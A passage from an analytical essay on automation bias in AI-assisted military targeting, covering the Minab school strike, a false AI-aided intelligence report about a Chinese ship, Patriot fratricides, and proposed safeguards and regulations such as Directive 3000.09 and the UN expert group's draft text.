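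Two other safeguards did not involve software. One was review by the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, but these had been cut by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve them. The other was an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether Central Command used it, though one former senior intelligence official thought skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

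Formal authority stayed with people, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. Many people had the right to remove the school from the target list, but they had neither the information that it was a school nor a reason to look for it.

UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence." They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. They were less interested in how the work was divided. The attacker remains legally responsible for verifying a target, whether the mistake comes from an analyst, a database or a program.

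### More software as the remedy

In response to the Minab school strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that should disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. A Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, adds that Central Command now uses more public data to track where civilians are, and that some officials and experts have privately warned that a similar strike remains quite likely.

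These changes make Maven more like the system some staff thought they already had. They could save many lives, because machines are well suited to the tedious work of comparing thousands of old entries with recent pictures and public maps. But they also give people a better reason to assume a target is sound when the software flags no problem.

Suppose a target list contains 100 outdated entries, and careful reviewers would find 60 of them. If new software finds 80 and its misses are unrelated to theirs, only eight will remain after both checks. If the reviewers stop checking, 20 will remain, which is still fewer than the 40 they would miss without the software. But if the software finds only 50 and the reviewers stop checking, 50 will remain, so adding the software will have made things worse. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are secret. The outcome also depends on whether the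 software uses sources other than the database that contained the mistake.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had produced it with the help of AI (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). By the time officials discovered this, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air.

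Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts the steps CNN's sources described. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report and sent out the report. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was actually carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

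The analyst could presumably have checked the chatbot's conclusion against the manifest, and was not under the time pressure of an approaching missile. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, which may be right, but nobody has explained why the analyst believed the answer. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the information came from.

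The commanders don't seem to have known at first that a machine had written the assessment, so they can't have been deferring to a machine. They trusted a colleague's report in a format they were used to trusting. An approval step wouldn't have warned them, and neither would training in the weaknesses of AI, unless someone had told them that AI was involved. A machine can therefore affect a decision through a human adviser, even when the person who decides isn't shown a machine recommendation.

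In this case, unlike the others, people caught the mistake. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, traced its contents to AI and called off the boarding. They had time because a cargo ship is slow and a boarding takes preparation, and they had a strong reason to be careful because a clash with China might have followed. People reviewing a proposed strike on one of a thousand buildings in Iran would have had neither the time nor such a strong reason for care.

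The error was caught only after the aircraft had taken off, and a safeguard that works that late is only slightly better than none. One source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war." CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that there are no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

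### Deference and orders

In several of these cases, operators approved wrong targets more because of their superiors' decisions than because of their own psychology. The Army trained Patriot crews to trust the system. The Israeli army, if +972's sources are right, approved Lavender's lists as a whole before officers saw the individual names. Crew members and officers who deferred to these systems were following their superiors' judgement that the systems could be trusted.

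If operators trust a machine too much out of habit, an army can show them its mistakes and train them to look for more. But when an order or an official standard requires that trust, such training mainly gives them doubts they aren't allowed to act on. Laboratory rates of deference are also a poor guide to how a unit under such rules will behave, because the participants were free to ignore the advice.

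After the F-18's loss, a single order greatly changed how Patriot was used. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, although the crews had the same software and training as the day before and probably trusted the machine almost as much. Hawley points out that the order also took Patriot out of combat, because there is often no time to ask permission to intercept a ballistic missile, but by luck no more missiles came.

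Reliance on Maven at Minab seems to have come partly from habit and partly from orders. Nobody has reported an order to trust Maven, and staff seem to have come to expect on their own that it would flag stale data. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often form ideas about them that differ from the contract. But an order to finalise targets for an overwhelming attack within days can undermine operators' control much as an order to trust the software would, because it leaves them no time to do anything else.

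### What accidents can't show

The public learns about accidents far more often than about mistakes that someone corrects in time. If an officer removes a school from a target list, there is no strike to investigate and usually no news story. Reporters found out about the Chinese ship only because people who knew about it were willing to talk.

A known accident proves that human review can fail, but it doesn't show how often. Suppose one unit's software proposes 40 wrong targets and its reviewers remove 39, while another unit's software proposes one wrong target and its reviewers miss it. Each unit carries out one wrongful strike, so the public record looks the same, although review worked far better in the first unit.

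Hawley reports that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft, a terrible record and important evidence of the danger to coalition pilots. But even a count of all the shots fired can't show how often crews deferred to the system, because it leaves out every occasion on which a crew saw an alarm and correctly held fire.

Nobody knows what unaided people would have done in these cases. At Minab, planners without Maven would have worked from the same outdated entry and might have attacked the same building. People have made similar mistakes without a targeting program, as when American planners bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. But planners who needed hours to prepare a list might have proposed fewer targets, or had longer to notice the football pitch. It would help to know how many similar errors Central Command made per thousand targets before it had Maven,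 though a fair comparison would also need similar targets and a similar amount of time.

People who explain an accident often have a stake in the explanation. A vendor would rather blame the data, while an army may prefer to blame one officer's failure to abort, and an officer the software. Investigators know the outcome, which makes the missed warning signs look more obvious than they were at the time. Hawley's defence of the tactical director in the F-18 case therefore deserves some weight, although he also had a professional stake, since he had predicted such accidents 11 years earlier.

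Accidents are better evidence about how control can fail than about how often it does. The Patriot cases show that a crew can fire without anyone having made an informed decision to do so. Minab shows that a wrong label can get past analysts, lawyers and commanders when they all depend on the same record. One well-documented example is enough to disprove the claim that a human in the loop will always prevent such mistakes. But no number of accidents can show that targeting software makes them more common, because that requires comparing how often people make them with and without it.

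## Rules and designs meant to keep the operator's decision independent

An army that uses targeting software can still try to keep authority with its operators by changing what they see and when, giving them more time, or making it easier for them to refuse. Most of these safeguards are easy to apply in planned attacks but difficult when a missile is approaching, and any of them can become a formality.

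### An answer before the advice

One safeguard, copied from the experiments, requires the operator to study the raw footage and enter "fire" or "hold" before seeing the machine's recommendation. The system logs both answers.

Having operators answer before they see the advice reveals when they defer to it, but there is little evidence that it prevents deference. Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments all answered first, yet those in the drone experiments still deferred to the advice in most disagreements. None of these experiments had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so they can't show how much answering first helped.

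The army would also have to hide more than the label, because an operator who sees only clips the software flagged can guess what it will recommend. Mixing in clips the software didn't flag would solve this but add work. Even without the extra clips, an officer who needs two minutes for each of 200 proposals would spend almost seven hours on first answers, and a crew facing a missile wouldn't have time for the procedure. A hurried operator can also defeat the procedure by entering "fire" every time and waiting for the machine's answer, although the log would show this.

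### Evidence from somewhere else

The operator's first answer is of little use unless it is based on evidence that could show the machine is wrong, such as a second drone feed or a recent satellite picture. Finding a recent picture may take minutes, while sending another drone may take an hour.

A second source helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. The House bill would require a source that isn't purely AI-generated, but that might not have saved the school in Minab, because people had created the outdated database entry. A better rule would require a recent source that is independent of the data behind the recommendation. Otherwise the operator may be comparing a record with a copy of itself. The software could help by showing where each label came from and when someone last confirmed it.

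### Showing how reliable the system is

ARI wants Congress to require that AI systems meet standards for reliability and human oversight before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card" that lists its training data, known failures and the uses it is not certified for. Maven shows why these conditions matter. Its vision software was trained on Middle Eastern images and was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until the training data included pictures of Ukraine.

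Operators respond to such information. The West Point cadets relied more on an adviser described as well tested, though it was no more accurate, so a misleading description could do harm. The most useful figure would be how often this kind of alarm has been right in similar terrain and weather.

Displaying a machine's reliability figure takes almost no time. But the operator can't use it to identify which alarms are false, and someone who sees "97 percent" beside every entry has a good reason to approve them all. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, a more detailed display didn't help people catch the more reliable aid's mistakes. Reliability figures can therefore help operators decide how much to trust a machine, but they don't give operators independent grounds to disagree with it.

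### Five seconds

ARI sets a minimum decision time of five seconds before any autonomous lethal engagement. It argues that people with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Its sources include a laboratory study of how quickly people in automated cars take in the traffic around them, which is a much easier task than working out whether someone is a fighter.

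ARI calls five seconds necessary but not sufficient for oversight. Yet it also argues that operators can't process a recommendation and override it when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which would make five seconds too short.

ARI also says that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, but the British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. If the board was right, the proposed five-second minimum would have changed nothing. The officers told +972 Magazine that they spent 20 seconds on each name, which is already four times that minimum.

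ARI would exclude time-critical defences because a missile flying at the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres in five seconds. A five-second delay doesn't hinder a planned strike on a building, but it does almost nothing to make the operator's decision more independent, since the operator can wait for the countdown to end and press the button.

The proposal's legal effect is more useful. It would make human approval the default, so commanders would have to justify a waiver to let a weapon fire without it. For attacks on people, a better minimum review time would depend on how long it takes to open the footage, read the source record and look for signs of civilians.

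### Fewer targets, and refusals that cost no more than approvals

A limit on targets per operator would protect the time needed for review. In the war with Iran, American and Israeli forces hit roughly 400 targets a day after the first few days. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 67 hours a day, or seven people working ten-hour shifts. Two separate reviews of every target would take 14 people. That is a small number for an army whose software lets 20 people do the targeting work of 2,000, although trained reviewers and fresh footage may be hard to find.

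If the reviewers work in parallel, the limit delays each strike by only ten minutes. But none of the experiments described here tested such a limit, so the case for it is based mostly on arithmetic and officers' accounts of being rushed. A commander could also raise the limit on the first day of a war, or count a list of 40 names as one target.

In veto mode, a weapon fires unless the operator objects, so an operator's silence can cause an attack. Requiring the operator's approval before firing would prevent this, but the experiment that favoured approval mode was very small, and a distracted operator may let a real threat through. The approval also has to be for the shot itself, unlike the order that led a Patriot unit to shoot down the F-18.

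An approval button gives an operator little control if refusing a strike leads to an inquiry. An army could ask for a short reason whether the operator approves or refuses, which the flight-simulator experiment that Cummings cites tends to support. If a superior orders a strike after the operator refuses, the army could also require the superior to sign for it. Writing a reason would take perhaps half a minute per target, but operators would probably start pasting the same one each time.

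### Planted errors

Operators who use a very accurate machine get little practice catching its mistakes. If one recommendation in 500 is wrong, an operator who reviews 50 a day will see an error about once every two weeks. Adding nine planted errors to every 500 cases would raise the rate to about one in 50 and increase the workload by less than 2 percent. Airport screening software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners which ones they missed.

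The Australian cadets' behaviour suggests this could work, since many of them stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. But those labels were wrong about half the time, and the same distrust might have been harmful with a more accurate system. Training should also include planted cases in which the machine is right and the picture is confusing, so that operators learn when to refuse, not just to refuse more often.

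A planted target must never reach a weapon. Using recorded missions is safest, but operators may be more careful when they know they are being tested. The exercise becomes a formality if the planted error is always a school bus, or if everyone knows which week the test takes place.

### What the American rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American government has explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that this judgment can consist of broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon and doesn't require manual control of it.

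Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that these defensive systems target equipment and not people. Both exempt types must still allow appropriate human judgment.

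The directive also requires training in a system's limitations and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. But it excludes systems that aren't weapons, so a program that only proposes targets seems to fall outside it, even if its users approve nearly everything it proposes.

The 2023 version of the directive was still current in spring 2026. The main recent change is that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. Congress will learn from these notices when officials skip a review, but not whether operators can challenge a recommendation.

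The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It isn't legally binding, but it covers decision support systems as well as weapons. It calls for training that helps people who use or approve military AI understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Such training would help an officer who trusts a list too much, but it wouldn't give her another source or more time to check the list.

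### The UN text

A UN group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), said states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also called for understandable interfaces and for limits on the duration, area and number of attacks. Another provision asked states to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or neutralise itself, so a self-destruct device could satisfy the provision even if no operator could stop the weapon.

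Governments disagreed about how firm the draft's two clauses on bias should be. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine wanted to change "should" to "must" because it considers reducing bias part of the precautions the law requires. Peru wanted one of the clauses to apply only "to the extent feasible".

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador and chair, circulated a revised draft on 3 September 2026. It still dealt with automation bias but added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on human judgment. According to a United Nations transcript, Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference".

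The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But the final text no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch did not list the automation-bias clause among the deletions, but the loss of the other terms still matters because an operator who can't predict or explain a system's behaviour has less reason to question its output.

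A more basic problem is that the clause on automation bias leaves out many of the systems whose operators are asked to approve a machine's recommendations. The December draft described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. In den Bosch later explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its designers intended, according to another United Nations transcript. A weapon with both an approval mode and an automatic mode might therefore be covered even when its crew uses approval mode. But a turret that can't fire until someone presses a button would not be covered, and neither would software that only recommends targets.

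States will find it hard to agree on stricter wording. Turkey said that references to control should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control. At a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, Russia said that each state should decide what form human control takes. The United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

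The November conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. Anews reports that they may recommend making it a binding protocol. In a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. But the conference works by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). A binding UN rule on these weapons is therefore unlikely before 2028, and one that closely followed the present text would not cover most targeting software.

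### Approving and being able to disagree

These rules and proposals require different things of the person who approves an attack:

| Rule or proposal | Must a person approve each attack? | What would help that person disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Training and a clear interface, for weapons only |
| Political Declaration | No | Training against automation bias, not binding |
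| UN experts' text | No | General requirement of control and judgment, for autonomous weapons only |
| House bill | A person must approve, oversee or otherwise take part in decisions to kill | A second source for the first five years, with missile defence exempt |
| ARI's proposal | Yes by default, with waivers and exclusions | At least five seconds |

None of the three existing texts requires a person to approve every attack. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons as those whose targets a person selects, but it doesn't require all weapons to be semi-autonomous. ARI's proposal comes closer to requiring approval than the House bill, which does more to give people grounds for refusing.

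In principle, the law of war already goes further than any of the five texts in the table. Its duty to verify targets makes little sense unless the person verifying a target could discover that it is the wrong one and act on that discovery. But the law doesn't specify how an army can prove that its operators are able to do this, and none of the five texts would require such proof.

### An audit that could tell the difference

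Suppose auditors want to know whether four units' approvals mean anything. Each unit reviews 10,000 strike recommendations over several months, and its operators record a first answer before they see the advice. The auditors secretly add 200 planted cases, with a safeguard that keeps them from reaching any weapon. In 100 of these, the machine wrongly recommends firing, and evidence that a careful reviewer could obtain shows the mistake. In the other 100, it is right. These are the invented results:

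| Unit | Wrong recommendations the operators doubted at first (of 100) | Wrong recommendations they finally refused (of 100) | Right recommendations they approved (of 100) | Approval rate for real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 76 | 96 | 95% |
| B | 84 | 25 | 99 | 99% |
| C | 92 | 90 | 60 | 59% |
| D | 12 | 8 | 97 | 97% |

The last column assumes that the machine is wrong in 2 percent of real cases and that operators treat real and planted cases alike. Out of every 1,000 real recommendations, Unit A would approve about five wrongful strikes, Unit B 15 and Unit D 18. An inspector who saw only the approval rates would probably worry about Unit C and see little difference among the others.

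Units A and B notice mistakes equally well, but Unit B's operators abandon 59 of their 84 correct doubts when they see the recommendation, while Unit A's abandon only eight. This is strong evidence that Unit B defers too much. Unit C refuses nearly every bad recommendation but also 40 percent of the good ones, which shows algorithm aversion. Unit D's operators rarely doubt the machine. They may have only a list of names, or may not have time to open the evidence that the auditors know is available.

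The log of real disagreements can't replace the planted errors. Suppose operators in Units A and B initially say "hold" for one in ten real targets. They would then disagree with the machine in about 115 of every 1,000 real cases, and the machine would be right in 98 of those. Unit A would give way in a little over half of the disagreements and Unit B in 87 percent. Unit A might look too deferential from the log alone, but the planted cases show that it mostly gives way when the machine is right.

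The log is still useful for checking the test. If operators catch nearly every planted error but later investigations find that they approved many real errors, they have probably learned to recognise the planted ones. A hundred wrong recommendations per unit are enough to distinguish Unit A from Unit B, but if each unit has ten operators, ten cases per person are too few to judge individuals fairly.

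These units need different remedies. Operators in Unit B need practice with planted errors, and perhaps a commander who doesn't punish refusals. Operators in Unit D need more time and a second source, and training alone would do little for them. Operators in Unit C need to see how often the machine was right when they refused.

The auditors should also follow each refusal up the chain of command. Unit A refuses about 54 of every 1,000 real recommendations. If its superiors routinely order 50 of those strikes anyway without looking at the operators' reasons, the operators are judging independently but have almost no effect on who gets attacked.
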